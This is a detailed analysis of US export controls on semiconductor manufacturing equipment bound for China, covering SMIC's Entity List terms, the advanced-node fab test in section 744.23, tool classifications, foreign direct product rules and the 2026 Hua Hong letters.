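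Commerce gave exporters contradictory answers about what "uniquely required" meant. According to Orrick, a senior BIS official said an item used both above and below 10 nm would receive case-by-case review. The same official said on another occasion that the phrase meant items that could be used to reach 10 nm and below but could also be used at larger nodes. An etcher used both above and below 10 nm would escape the presumption of denial under the first answer and face it under the second. BIS officials said they intended to cover only a very limited set of chokepoint technologies, which fits the first answer better. Orrick still warned that other departments might reach their own view or reject applications under case-by-case review.

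Tech Wire Asia (2021) reported that exporters adopted the narrow reading, even for tools that SMIC could adjust to make smaller chips. Taiwan News had pointed out this gap within days of the listing, and a year later it was the basis for the complaint that the wording had become meaningless.

The complaint is fair about the presumption of denial, which applied to hardly any of the machines in a working fab. But that did not mean suppliers could ship whatever they liked. Tech Wire Asia's *As China cracks Western monopoly on CPU chips*, drawing on Reuters, describes long delays while departments argued over which exports to approve.

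SMIC's progress is stronger evidence against the "uniquely required" wording. According to ChinaFile, TechInsights concluded in 2022 that SMIC had made 7 nm chips with tools designed for 14 nm and above. If so, SMIC got below the 10 nm threshold without any machine uniquely required to do so, and even strict enforcement of the presumption of denial would not have prevented this.

### Licences for SMIC's suppliers, 2020–2021

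Congress released figures on SMIC's licences on 21 October 2021, after a vote by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In the committee's *McCaul Brings Transparency to Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*, McCaul argued that the debate had until then rested on "rhetoric and anecdotes". The figures cover 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, and Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* gives the exact totals.

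| Outcome of SMIC applications | Number | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 188 | $41.89 billion |
| Returned without action | 17 | $1.16 billion |
| Denied | 1 | $57.4 million |
| Total | 206 | $43.11 billion |

BIS therefore approved 91 per cent of the applications. For comparison, about a third of applications involving any listed party in China between 2018 and 2023 were denied, were returned, or led to licences that BIS later revoked, according to BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024).

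For SMIC, the presumption of denial applied only to uniquely required items, so a high approval rate is roughly what one would expect under the published policy. Exporters tend not to apply when they expect a refusal, which also raises the rate. Foley Hoag, however, saw the high rate as the opposite of a presumption of denial. The records are an imperfect test of the December 2020 wording because the first 39 of the 162 days they cover came before SMIC's listing.

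Many of the licences had little to do with advanced equipment. Freifeld and Alper (2021) report in *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* that 121 of the 188 were for non-sensitive goods, which needed a licence only because the buyer was on the Entity List. That label is a little misleading for chipmaking, because many ordinary etching and deposition tools did not normally need a licence for China at the time. A licence for an etcher like the imaginary one could have been among the 121.

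The $41.89 billion is the value of goods that exporters had permission to ship, not the value they shipped. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), written for a later release of licence data, explains why the two can differ. A licence is generally valid for four years, and the applicant estimates the quantity and value for the whole period. Exporters leave many licences partly unused. Commerce told Freifeld and Alper in 2021 that exporters use around half of all licences. BIS also notes that the listed company may be only an intermediary, with the goods going to someone else.

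Commerce had an obvious interest in making the figures look smaller, but SMIC's budget supports its point. In less than six months, BIS approved licences worth nearly ten times the $4.3 billion that SMIC planned to invest in 2021. Spread evenly over four years, the licences still come to about $10.5 billion a year, more than twice that budget. The comparison is rough because SMIC also buys materials and other goods that do not count as capital spending. Still, the gap is far too large for the licence total to measure deliveries, and the number of chipmaking tools SMIC received cannot be worked out from the published totals.

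BIS also said that the existence of approved licences was "not, by itself, sufficient to draw accurate conclusions" about its policy, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. That is true, but the licence totals also can't establish a former Commerce official's claim, made to Freifeld and Alper, that the policy had kept leading-edge technology from SMIC and Huawei without needless harm to other exports.

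### "Capable of producing"

The main alternative was the wording McCaul and Rubio had requested, which would restrict any tool "capable of producing" chips at the chosen node. In a January 2022 letter that gave no node number, Republican senators Hagerty and Cotton (2022) asked Raimondo whether she supported the same change, which they said would "close an important loophole".

Under this wording, officials would have to presume denial for the etcher because it can work at 14 and 7 nm, even if the buyer wants it to make 28 nm chips for cars.

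Such a rule would have affected a large amount of ordinary production. In September 2021 SMIC announced an $8.87 billion fab with Shanghai's city government, according to Silicon UK. It was to make chips at 28 nm and older nodes, with a target of 100,000 wafers of 300 mm a month, nearly seven times SMIC's entire FinFET capacity at the end of 2020. If most of the tools for that fab could also work at 14 nm, as the claims about reuse between nodes imply, their suppliers would have faced a presumption of denial even though the fab planned no 14 nm production.

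The industry objects for this reason. Leonard and King write that the change might severely limit sales to SMIC by Applied Materials, KLA and Lam. Commerce's argument about losing business to foreign rivals is stronger against "capable of" than against any particular node number, because the wording would reduce American companies' sales to older production lines that the threshold was not meant to affect.

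In their letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) published, McCaul and Rubio also asked Commerce to extend the foreign direct product rule to any chipmaking equipment for SMIC that was built with American technology or contained it. A Japanese company would then need a US licence to sell SMIC such an etcher, so it could not simply replace an American supplier. Hagerty and Cotton also raised the idea. Extending the rule would reduce foreign rivals' advantage, but it would not restore the American companies' lost sales, and it would impose US rules on companies in allied countries.

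A capability test has the practical advantage of depending on the machine, which the exporter knows much better than its customer's fab. If officials refuse every machine that can make advanced chips, they also have less need to worry that SMIC will buy one for an old line and move it to a new line.

Capability can still be hard to define, even for lithography. The finest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

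half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes the range of angles at which the lens can focus light, and k₁ depends on how the fab runs the process. For a leading DUV immersion scanner, the wavelength is 193 nm, the numerical aperture is 1.35 and a practical k₁ is about 0.27. These values give a half-pitch of about 39 nm, or lines about 77 nm apart.

The finest wires in TSMC's 28 nm chips are about 90 nm apart, so one exposure is enough. The spacing is 70 nm in its 16 nm chips and 40 nm in its 7 nm chips, so both need more than one exposure. With multi-patterning, the same scanner can be used for all three nodes, so regulators using "capable of" have to specify whether they mean with one exposure or several. The etcher has no comparable formula, so officials would have to rely on its maker's specifications or on evidence that a fab somewhere uses it at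 the restricted node.

Strictly speaking, no single tool is "capable of producing" a chip, because every chip needs many tools. Leonard and King report the proposal as "capable for use", which avoids this problem but shows more plainly how broad the test is, since almost any machine in a fab could be used in some way to make advanced chips.

### Use at a fab that makes advanced chips

By July 2022, according to Silicon UK's account of the Reuters report, Commerce was instead considering a ban on exports of chipmaking tools to factories in China working at 14 nm and below. The same tools could still go to a company's other plants if those plants made older chips. ITPro's *US seeks to ban shipments of chipmaking tools to China's SMIC* notes that officials had not yet drafted a formal proposal and would seek support from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

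Some readers, including Tom's Hardware, were unsure whether the limit covered tools used for 14 nm production or all tools for any company able to produce at 14 nm. The second reading would have cut off SMIC's car-chip plants along with its advanced ones. Lam's managers, in remarks published by SemiWiki, soon made clear to investors that the limit applied to particular fabs. Caixin's *U.S. Expands Ban on Sales of Chipmaking Gear to China* (2022) describes SMIC as the only Chinese company then making 14 nm chips, so a 14 nm fab test would at first have affected only SMIC among Chinese-owned foundries.

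Commerce could use such a test to allow the etcher at a 28 nm fab and refuse it at a 14 nm one. This fits the stated aim of holding back SMIC's advanced production while protecting the supply of common chips. Inside the restricted fab, the test can also be stricter than "capable of", because it can cover equipment that an advanced fab needs but that may have no specification tying it to any node, such as a pump or a cleaning machine. The rule that followed in October 2022 covers these machines too.

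The disadvantage is that the exporter can no longer find the answer in its own catalogue. It has to know what the fab makes now and what it will make once the machine arrives. A company may run two nodes in one building, convert an older line or move a machine to another site. SMIC's 7 nm chips show that this information can come too late, because TechInsights identified the process from finished chips, after the tools that made them were already in place.

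These difficulties continued after the first rules took effect. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't working on list of Chinese fabs* reports that officials were preparing a list of restricted plants to make compliance easier for toolmakers. According to Fortune (2025), the Biden administration had effectively blocked shipments to some SMIC plants and reviewed shipments to others case by case, and some officials in the second Trump administration worried that SMIC might buy tools for the second group and use them in the first.

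### The same etcher under each test

The table assumes that SMIC is the buyer. Each column uses the node number that officials attached to that test when they adopted or discussed it.

| Where the etcher is going | "Uniquely required" for 10 nm and below | "Capable of producing" 14 nm and below | Use at a fab making 14 nm and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm fab | Case by case | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
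| 14 nm fab | Case by case | Presumption of denial | Ban |
| 7 nm fab | Case by case | Presumption of denial | Ban |

The destination affects the published policy only under the fab test, and for the etcher the same is true of the node number. If Commerce had raised the "uniquely required" threshold from 10 to 16 nm, the etcher would still have received case-by-case review, because it also works at 28 nm. If Congress had won "capable of producing" but kept 10 nm, the etcher would still have faced a presumption of denial, because it also works at 7 nm. Under a fab test, the choice between 10 and 14 nm decides whether the 14 nm fab can receive it. For machines that work across many nodes, Hagerty and Cotton were therefore right to concentrate on the wording. The number mattered more for machines with a real limit between the proposed thresholds, and for any rule based on the fab.

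The fab test best fits a policy that tries to spare ordinary chips, because the other two treat a car-chip line and a 7 nm line alike. But it is also the test a buyer can most easily defeat by moving a machine after delivery.

In practice, the first column was less uniform than it looks. Case-by-case review let officials ask where the etcher was going, and Reuters' sources said in July 2022 that Commerce was already applying the factory-by-factory approach to SMIC unofficially. An exporter could therefore have read the published policy correctly and still misjudged its chances of getting a license for an etcher bound for SMIC's 14 nm fab. By 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was reviewing SMIC applications under the China-wide restrictions on advanced chips.

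## Deciding whether a Chinese fab falls under the cut-off

Since October 2022, when the fab test became a general rule, an exporter has had to classify its customer's factory before it can tell whether a shipment needs a licence. Section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sets out which factories and shipments the requirement covers, and the glossary in part 772 defines the advanced chips that bring a factory under that section. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the definition in October 2023 to replace criteria it had repeated in several places.

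### Which chips count as advanced

A logic chip is advanced if it either uses "a non-planar transistor architecture" or has a production node of "16/14 nanometers or less". NAND flash memory (used for storage) is advanced at 128 layers or more. DRAM was advanced at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) changed the test, with compliance required from 31 December 2024.

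In comments on the 2022 rule, one company told BIS that "technology node" had no consistent technical meaning. BIS agreed and tied the term to the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an engineering forecast from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. For logic chips, "node" now means the "Node Range" in the roadmap's white paper *More Moore*.

This gives everyone the same scale, and later editions of the roadmap cannot change it. But the nodes are still industry labels. The definition sets no gate pitch, metal pitch or transistor density at which a logic process becomes advanced, so an exporter still has to decide where a process with an unusual name belongs on the scale.

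The transistor test makes it easier to decide whether a fab falls under the cut-off, which is probably why the definition includes it. Inspectors can see fins whatever the foundry calls its process. SMIC's N+1 and N+2 have no nanometre figure in their names, and a company could sell a FinFET process as "20 nm" if only the label mattered. The test also covers the gate-all-around transistors that are replacing FinFETs at the newest nodes, so BIS does not have to rewrite it for each new design.

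The definition covers some older technology. Intel was using fins at 22 nm in 2011, and a Chinese fab that copied that process today would count as advanced because of its fins, although its node label is well above 16 nm. The node test matters for flat transistors at 14 nm, which engineers have built on wafers with a buried layer of insulation.

### Which shipments need a licence

A single advanced process can bring a whole factory under section 744.23. An exporter that knows a facility produces advanced chips needs a licence even for items that will help make only older chips there. A separate provision applies to exporters that don't know what the fab makes, but it covers only the chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology in product groups B to E of Category 3 of the Commerce Control List.

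| What the exporter knows about the facility | Chipmaking items on the control list | Everything else subject to the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| It produces advanced chips | Licence | Licence |
| It produces only older chips | No licence under this provision | No licence under this provision |
| It produces chips, but the node is unknown | Licence | No licence under this provision |

Even where the table shows no licence requirement, other rules may impose one, for example if the buyer is on the Entity List or if the machine needs a licence for China regardless of what the fab makes.

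The Bureau of Industry and Security's current text of section 744.23 applies to facilities in Macau and in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. The owner's nationality does not affect whether a fab counts as advanced. TSMC's 16 nm fab in China and SMIC's 14 nm fab both meet the definition, and officials consider ownership only when they review the license application.

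Section 744.6 uses the same definition to restrict work by US citizens, who may need a licence to install or service a machine at a Chinese company's advanced fab even if the machine is outside the EAR. Since the 2023 changes, this restriction has not applied to people working for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer.

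### Buildings, pilot lines and unfinished fabs

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that "facilities" means buildings, because one location can hold production lines at different nodes. If a company makes 14 nm chips in one building and 28 nm chips in the next, only the first building is an advanced-node fab.

If a foundry has a 28 nm line and a 14 nm line in the same building, the whole building is covered. A supplier then needs a licence to ship etchers, cleaning chemicals or spare parts for the 28 nm line. The rule sets no minimum share of output, so a small 14 nm line has the same effect as a large one. A foundry that wants to keep buying American tools for its older chips therefore has good reason to put its advanced line in a separate building. Officials can check a building more easily than they can follow each machine inside it, but the distinction is crude,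 since two identical 28 nm lines can get opposite treatment depending on what else is in the building.

BIS excludes a facility where only development takes place, because it did not want to cover offices that design phone chips for production elsewhere. But if a building produces any advanced chips, development work there is covered too. In 2023 BIS replaced "fabrication" with "production", partly because some companies had read "fabrication facility" to mean only the clean room or production floor. BIS wanted to include late-stage product engineering, early manufacturing steps, and research fabs that may never make chips in volume.

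This leaves the status of pilot lines unclear. The EAR's general definition of development covers every stage before serial production, including pilot production. Under that definition, a fab running a few trial wafers at 7 nm might count as a development site and fall outside the rule. BIS's explanation suggests that the agency wants the rule to cover such a fab. An exporter would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading and can ask BIS for an advisory opinion before shipping.

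The wording of Section 744.23 is also unclear about unfinished fabs, because it refers to facilities where production "occurs". But BIS told exporters in 2023 that they must consider whether the chips "are or will be" advanced. A supplier that knows a new building is meant for 14 nm chips should therefore apply for a licence before it ships the first machine. A supplier with good reason to believe the building is for 28 nm chips does not need a licence under this provision, and one that has no indication either way should treat the node as unknown.

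Whether a sale is a violation depends on what the exporter knew at the time of shipment. If a 28 nm fab unexpectedly converts to 14 nm two years after buying an etcher, the original sale does not become a violation. Later shipments of spare parts would need a licence, though, because they would be going to an advanced-node fab.

Packaging plants are mostly outside the rule. BIS excludes assembly, testing and packaging that do not alter a chip's technology level, so a plant that only packages 7 nm chips made elsewhere is not an advanced-node fab. A maker of test equipment had pointed out that its machines were used after the chips were finished and did not affect any feature in the definition.

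### What an exporter has to know

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS calls such deliberate avoidance self-blinding and treats it as a violation in its own right.

A signed statement from the customer is useful but not conclusive. The Bureau of Industry and Security says exporters must weigh everything they learn in the normal course of business. Toolmakers learn a great deal this way because they typically have staff on site to help run their machines. If an engineer sees wafers with fins coming off a line, that is hard to reconcile with a certificate describing the building as a 28 nm planar fab.

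Exporters also have to look for red flags, which are circumstances suggesting that an item may be going to a prohibited use, user or place. Examples in BIS's long-standing guidance include a buyer who turns down routine installation or training, and a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business. BIS added eight more in December 2024, including an order for equipment designed for advanced chips from a fab that supposedly makes only older ones, and an order for chipmaking equipment from a distributor that does no manufacturing. An exporter that sees a red flag must investigate. If it cannot find a satisfactory explanation, it should hold the shipment or apply for a licence.

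Under Section 744.23, an exporter of chipmaking items needs a licence if it knows its product will help make chips in China but cannot find out at which node. Most other end-use rules let an exporter go ahead if it sees no red flags and knows of no prohibited use. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a distributor that knows some of its products go to older fabs but can't trace all of them. The distributor needs a licence for the entire shipment unless it can identify which items fall outside the rule.

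The requirement also applies to component suppliers. Suppose an American company sells a component to a manufacturer in a third country, knowing that the manufacturer will build it into a machine for an advanced-node fab in China. The American company needs a licence for that sale, even though it never deals with the fab.

Suppliers complained in their comments on the 2022 rule that a maker of parts or materials may have no practical way to learn a fab's node, because several layers of buyers can separate the two. One company predicted that exporters would either abandon lawful sales or lose customers while waiting for licences they didn't need. BIS accepted that the provision could be hard to comply with but kept it on national security grounds. It expected unnecessary caution to decline as it published guidance, as had happened with its rule on military end users. It also noted that exporters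 can apply for a licence before they have a purchase order.

BIS argued that Chinese companies could reduce the burden by disclosing their capabilities. That is reasonable for a fab that makes only 28 nm chips, since disclosure lets its suppliers ship without a licence under this provision. A fab making 14 nm chips has no such incentive, because disclosure would lead to a presumption of denial. The unknown-node provision at least stops it from keeping its access to listed tools by saying nothing. If a fab lies convincingly, the provision depends on exporters noticing the red flags.

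### Naming fabs instead of describing them

Several commenters asked BIS to publish a list of advanced-node fabs. They said that without one, companies spent many hours on research, and two exporters could reach different conclusions about the same customer, in which case the more cautious exporter would lose the sale to the other.

BIS replied that it also preferred to use the Entity List where possible, but that any list would be incomplete and exporters would still have to investigate unlisted companies. In December 2024 it partly met the request. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, BIS added 140 entities involved in making advanced chips or the equipment for them, and modified 14 existing entries.

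Some of these entries are marked "Footnote 5", which extends US controls to certain foreign-made products sent to the company. Shipments to a Footnote 5 company are exempt from both the known-node and unknown-node provisions of section 744.23 because separate licence requirements apply to the company. Exporters therefore no longer have to work out the node of each of its buildings to apply section 744.23. They still have to do so for every other fab, and the Bureau of Industry and Security stated in guidance from the same month that due diligence must continue.

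### The Hua Hong letters of April 2026

In April 2026, the Commerce Department ordered several equipment companies to halt certain shipments to two Hua Hong facilities, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. US officials believed the two sites might make China's most sophisticated chips. The report's unnamed sources believed Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among the companies that received letters. Commerce declined to comment.

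One of the facilities was Fab 6 in Shanghai, which Hua Hong's affiliate Huali advertised as a 28/22 nm plant. That would put it outside the definition if the transistors were planar. But Reuters had reported in March that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process there. Research had begun in 2025 with help from Huawei-backed SiCarrier, and Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei was reportedly planning to move some of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

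The other facility, 8a, did not appear on Huali's website, and the sources believed that it was still under construction.

Fab 6 and 8a are two of the hard cases in the rule. If Fab 6 was still only developing its 7 nm process in April, a supplier could argue that the building had no advanced production. That argument would have been weak for any supplier that had read the March report, since a tool installed that spring might well be in use when 7 nm production began. Under BIS's reading of the unknown-node provision, a supplier that did not know what 8a would make should already have applied for a licence for listed chipmaking tools.

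Before April, each supplier had to weigh Huali's website against press reports and whatever its own engineers had seen to determine the node. A supplier that received a letter no longer had to prove anything about the node, so the letters may have done more to resolve this factual question than to change the law. They covered materials as well as tools, and the sources said they were intended to stop shipments to Huali too.

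A letter let Commerce address the two sites faster than a published rule would have. Speed mattered if Huali was only months from production, because a fab could install a lot of equipment while officials drafted a rule. Changing the definition would also have done little good, since 7 nm was already well within it and the uncertainty was about what was happening at the two sites.

Companies without letters still had to make their own judgement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the letters overdue and welcome, but said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. According to The Standard, Hua Hong might be able to replace the American machines with foreign or Chinese ones. One source thought American suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially those equipping a new fab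 or one converting to more advanced chips. In 2022 a general rule followed the letters, but one may not this time, because the second Trump administration has not always turned its letters into regulations.

### The 16/14 nm line for foundries' customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also uses the 16/14 nm line to control chips that foundries make for other companies. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packaging companies. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, if a foundry wants to export a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip unless the foundry shows otherwise. This applies even to an ordinary phone processor. The foundry originally had three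 ways to show this, but a rule effective on 19 November 2026 removed two of them where the chip's designer is in China or one of several other countries, or has its ultimate parent there (The National Law Review, 2026). Such a designer now generally needs BIS's approval or authorisation. When the designer has neither, section 744.23 now requires a licence to export these data-centre chips anywhere in the world.

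The November rule deals mainly with remote access to computing power in data centres and does not appear to have changed the cut-off. Neither The National Law Review nor the list of significant changes in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) mentions a new definition of advanced-node chips.

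## Deciding whether a tool may be shipped

US rules can require a licence because of what the customer's fab makes, the machine itself, the buyer, or the exporter's work after delivery. The table lists the questions an exporter would normally ask, in order. An ECCN (Export Control Classification Number) is the code for an item on the Commerce Control List.

| Question | Provision | What follows |
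|---|---|---|
| Is the tool subject to the EAR? | Sections 734.4 and 734.9, for foreign-made tools | If not, the tool needs no US licence |
| Is it an advanced tool controlled for China whatever the fab makes? | ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002; sections 742.4(a)(4) and 742.6(a)(6) | If so, a licence |
| Is the buyer, or an owner of the buyer, on the Entity List? | Section 744.11; supplement no. 4 to part 744 | If the buyer is, a licence for the items in its entry; ownership alone does not count at present |
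| Does the fab make advanced chips, or is its node unknown? | Section 744.23(a)(2) | If so, a licence, for any item or for chipmaking items only |
| How will officials judge the application? | Sections 742.4(b)(2) and 744.23(d); the buyer's Entity List entry | Presumption of denial, case by case, or presumption of approval |
| Will the exporter also send parts or engineers? | Sections 734.19, 744.6 and 744.23 | Possibly further licences |

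An exporter that finds a licence requirement early should still work through the later questions, because the answers can lead to a stricter review policy. A machine shipped from the United States is always subject to the EAR. Whether a machine shipped from elsewhere is subject to the EAR depends partly on its ECCN, so the exporter has to check the tool lists first.

### The lists of advanced tools

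In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a new code, ECCN 3B090, for machines it considered essential to making advanced chips, mostly deposition tools. Exporters needed a licence to send them to China and, from January 2023, to Macau. In October 2023 BIS abolished the code and moved its contents into the existing ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002, expecting this to make compliance and enforcement easier worldwide. It also added more types of machine and extended the licence requirement to all the countries in Group D:5.

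Companies commenting on the 2022 list objected that the United States had acted without its allies and that foreign toolmakers would "design out" American parts to escape the rules. BIS replied that the matter was too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it still hoped the Arrangement would adopt the controls.

The third list, released in December 2024, added 24 types of equipment and three types of software, according to *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2024). The accompanying rule also divided the machines into two groups. ECCN 3B001 now includes the tools that BIS believes fabs use only for advanced chips, or that toolmakers design specifically for them. Tools that help make advanced chips but also have legitimate uses at older nodes went into two new codes, 3B993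 and 3B994. BIS decided that this second group did not warrant a China-wide licence requirement or a presumption of denial.

The division between ECCNs 3B001 and 3B993 revives the 2020 argument over SMIC's listing. 3B001 roughly corresponds to "uniquely required" and 3B993 to "capable of". But this time BIS specified each machine's technical characteristics, so exporters don't have to guess what the phrases mean.

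In lithography, for example, overlay is the error with which a scanner lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer. It matters most in multi-patterning. In a 7 nm chip with wires 40 nm apart, center to center, each wire and each gap is about 20 nm wide. If the fab prints alternate wires in separate passes and the second pass lands 2 nm to one side, the gaps become 18 and 22 nm. An error of 5 nm would leave gaps of 15 and 25 nm, and the wires would be much more likely to short-circuit across the narrow gaps.

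BIS uses overlay to sort both DUV immersion scanners and nanoimprint machines, which stamp a pattern into the resist instead of projecting it. The overlay thresholds for scanners apply to machines that can print features of 45 nm or less.

| Machine | Overlay | ECCN | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion scanner | 1.50 nm or less | 3B001.f.1 | For every fab |
| DUV immersion scanner | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | 3B993.f.1 | Depends on the buyer and the fab |
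| Nanoimprint machine | Below 1.5 nm | 3B001.f.5 | For every fab |
| Nanoimprint machine | 1.5 to 4.0 nm | 3B993.f.2 | Depends on the buyer and the fab |

An exporter can check such a figure against its own test data, without knowing anything about the customer. But scanners with overlays of 1.5 and 1.6 nm fall under different codes, even though they differ by less than the width of an atom. A fab can also improve its overlay after delivery by measuring each wafer and feeding the results back to the scanner. BIS therefore added some of the measuring machines to 3B993, along with equipment and software that raise the output of controlled DUV scanners.

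Etchers have no overlay, so BIS uses other characteristics to define which ones are controlled. One entry in 3B001 covers etchers that switch gases within 300 milliseconds and hold the wafer on a plate with at least 20 separately heated zones. The matching entry in 3B993, which is newer, extends the limits to 500 milliseconds and ten zones. An etcher with 15 zones falls outside the older entry but is covered by the newer one if it switches gases within 500 milliseconds.

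None of these figures is a node, and they don't all correspond to the same node. 3B001 describes one deposition tool partly by a metal pitch below 24 nm, far tighter than the 40 nm pitch of TSMC's 7 nm chips. A tool can therefore be useful at 14 or even 7 nm and still be outside 3B001. The etcher imagined earlier, sold unchanged for 28, 14 and 7 nm lines, could well be such a tool. If it also did not meet the figures in 3B993 and 3B994, it would normally be classified under ECCN 3B991, the code for ordinary chipmaking equipment, and that classification would not require a licence for China.

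### Tools made outside the United States

A foreign-made machine going to China traditionally came under the EAR if controlled American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value. In October 2023 BIS lowered that threshold to zero for certain immersion scanners bound for advanced fabs, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. Japan had added immersion scanners and other advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list that July.

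In December 2024 BIS abolished the minimum American-content threshold for many chipmaking tools if they contain an American chip. It also added two foreign direct product rules for machines with no American parts.

Section 734.9(k) covers most of the advanced tools in 3B001 and one type in 3B002, if the seller knows they are going to China, Macau or another country in Group D:5. Section 734.9(e)(3) covers a wider range of machines, including ordinary ones in 3B991, but only when a company marked Footnote 5 on the Entity List is a party to the sale or has ordered the equipment that the machine will go into.

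Under both rules, a single chip can bring a machine under the EAR. Suppose a South Korean company builds an etcher with a controller chip from a Taiwanese foundry, and the foundry made that chip with an American deposition tool. The tool counts as a "major component" of the foundry's plant, which makes the chip a product of that plant for the purposes of the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats any chip in a machine as a red flag because American tools are so common in fabs, and the seller must resolve that red flag before shipping. Since all modern chipmaking tools contain chips, the two rules' practical limits are the type of machine, the buyer and the country exemptions.

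Supplement no. 4 to part 742 lists about thirty exempted countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. A company in one of these countries needs no US licence under the tool list to send a 3B001 machine to China, provided neither it nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Companies in other countries get the same treatment if their government adopts equivalent controls, which gives South Korea, for example, a reason to copy the American list, while Japan and the Netherlands are exempt without having to match it. BIS says the exempted governments have the authority to control key tools, but they may not use it.

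The exemption from the tool list also leaves open whether a 3B001 tool shipped from Japan to an advanced fab needs a US licence. The exemption removes the licence requirement in sections 742.4 and 742.6, but the tool is still "subject to the EAR" under section 734.9(k). Section 744.23 requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR that will help make chips at an advanced fab, and it contains no matching exemption. Read literally, it would require a licence for the Japanese tool, which seems contrary to the purpose of exempting Japan. A seller in that position should get BIS's answer in writing.

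For Footnote 5 buyers, the licence requirement depends on where the machine is shipped from and where the seller's ultimate parent is headquartered. The table simplifies section 744.11(a)(2)(v), and its examples are mine. A seller whose ultimate parent is in China or Macau needs a licence for 3B993 machines wherever it ships from.

| Shipped from | Seller's parent based in | Foreign-made machines that need a US licence |
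|---|---|---|
| An exempted country, such as Japan | Japan | Generally none |
| South Korea | South Korea | 3B993, unless Korea has equivalent controls |
| Malaysia | Japan | 3B993 |
| Malaysia | United States | Most chipmaking equipment, including ordinary tools in 3B991 |

The last row is relevant to Chris McGuire's point about the Hua Hong letters and American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. The December 2024 rule already covers much of what those subsidiaries sell to Footnote 5 buyers, but an American company's factory in Malaysia may be able to ship other buyers an ordinary etcher that the parent could not send from California.

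BIS expected the rule to add about 75 licence applications a year. That is few for a rule that covers so many foreign machines, but Japan and the Netherlands are exempt.

### SMIC's entries and the 10 nm wording

In December 2020, BIS put the 10 nm threshold in the review-policy column of SMIC's own entries on the Entity List. The threshold has never been part of the China-wide rules, so it applies only where an entry still contains it. SMIC is several companies with separate entries, and BIS can change one entry without changing the others. In December 2024, it added a Footnote 5 mark to the entries of some companies already listed. An exporter therefore has to read the current entry for the exact SMIC company named in the order.

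Even where the 2020 wording remains, its 10 nm threshold now has little effect on licensing. If a SMIC company without a Footnote 5 mark runs a 14 nm fab, section 744.23 already applies a presumption of denial to any item, at a higher threshold than 10 nm. If the company runs a 28 nm fab, it has no obvious need for a tool "uniquely required" at 10 nm, and an order for one would be a red flag. Suppliers to SMIC's older fabs rely on the other half of the 2020 wording, which provides for case-by-case review of items not uniquely required at 10 nm.

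A company with a Footnote 5 mark is exempt from the fab provisions of section 744.23, so that section's presumption of denial does not apply to it. Officials look first to the review policy in the company's own entry. If the entry has none, the Bureau of Industry and Security provides for case-by-case review where a foreign machine not subject to the license requirement does the same job. A supplier that saw the 2020 wording beside a Footnote 5 mark could argue for case-by-case review even at 14 nm. Relying on that argument would be unwise, since officials can also refuse a license under case-by-case review.

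BIS also created License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility for fabs on the Entity List that make only older chips. It lets suppliers ship ordinary equipment without applying for a licence, but not tools in 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 or 3B994. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days, and confirm every year that the machine is not making advanced chips. If the supplier learns that the fab has switched to advanced chips, it must report this within one business day. The exception applies only if the company's Entity List entry refers to it, and at first only one company's did. BIS expected 306 advance notices a year, which suggests that a single older fab can buy a lot of equipment.

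### Companies owned by a listed company

Entity List restrictions do not currently apply to an unlisted buyer just because a listed company owns it. BIS published a rule on 30 September 2025 that would have changed this, suspended it from 10 November that year, and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Under the suspended rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) summarised it, a company at least half owned by listed companies would automatically come under the Entity List restrictions. BIS would add the holdings of different listed owners together, so stakes of 30 and 25 per cent would be enough. The rule would also apply through chains of ownership. If SMIC owned 60 per cent of a holding company that owned half of a fab, the rule would cover the fab even though SMIC's economic share was only 30 per cent. A covered company would be subject to the most restrictive terms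 that applied to any of its listed owners.

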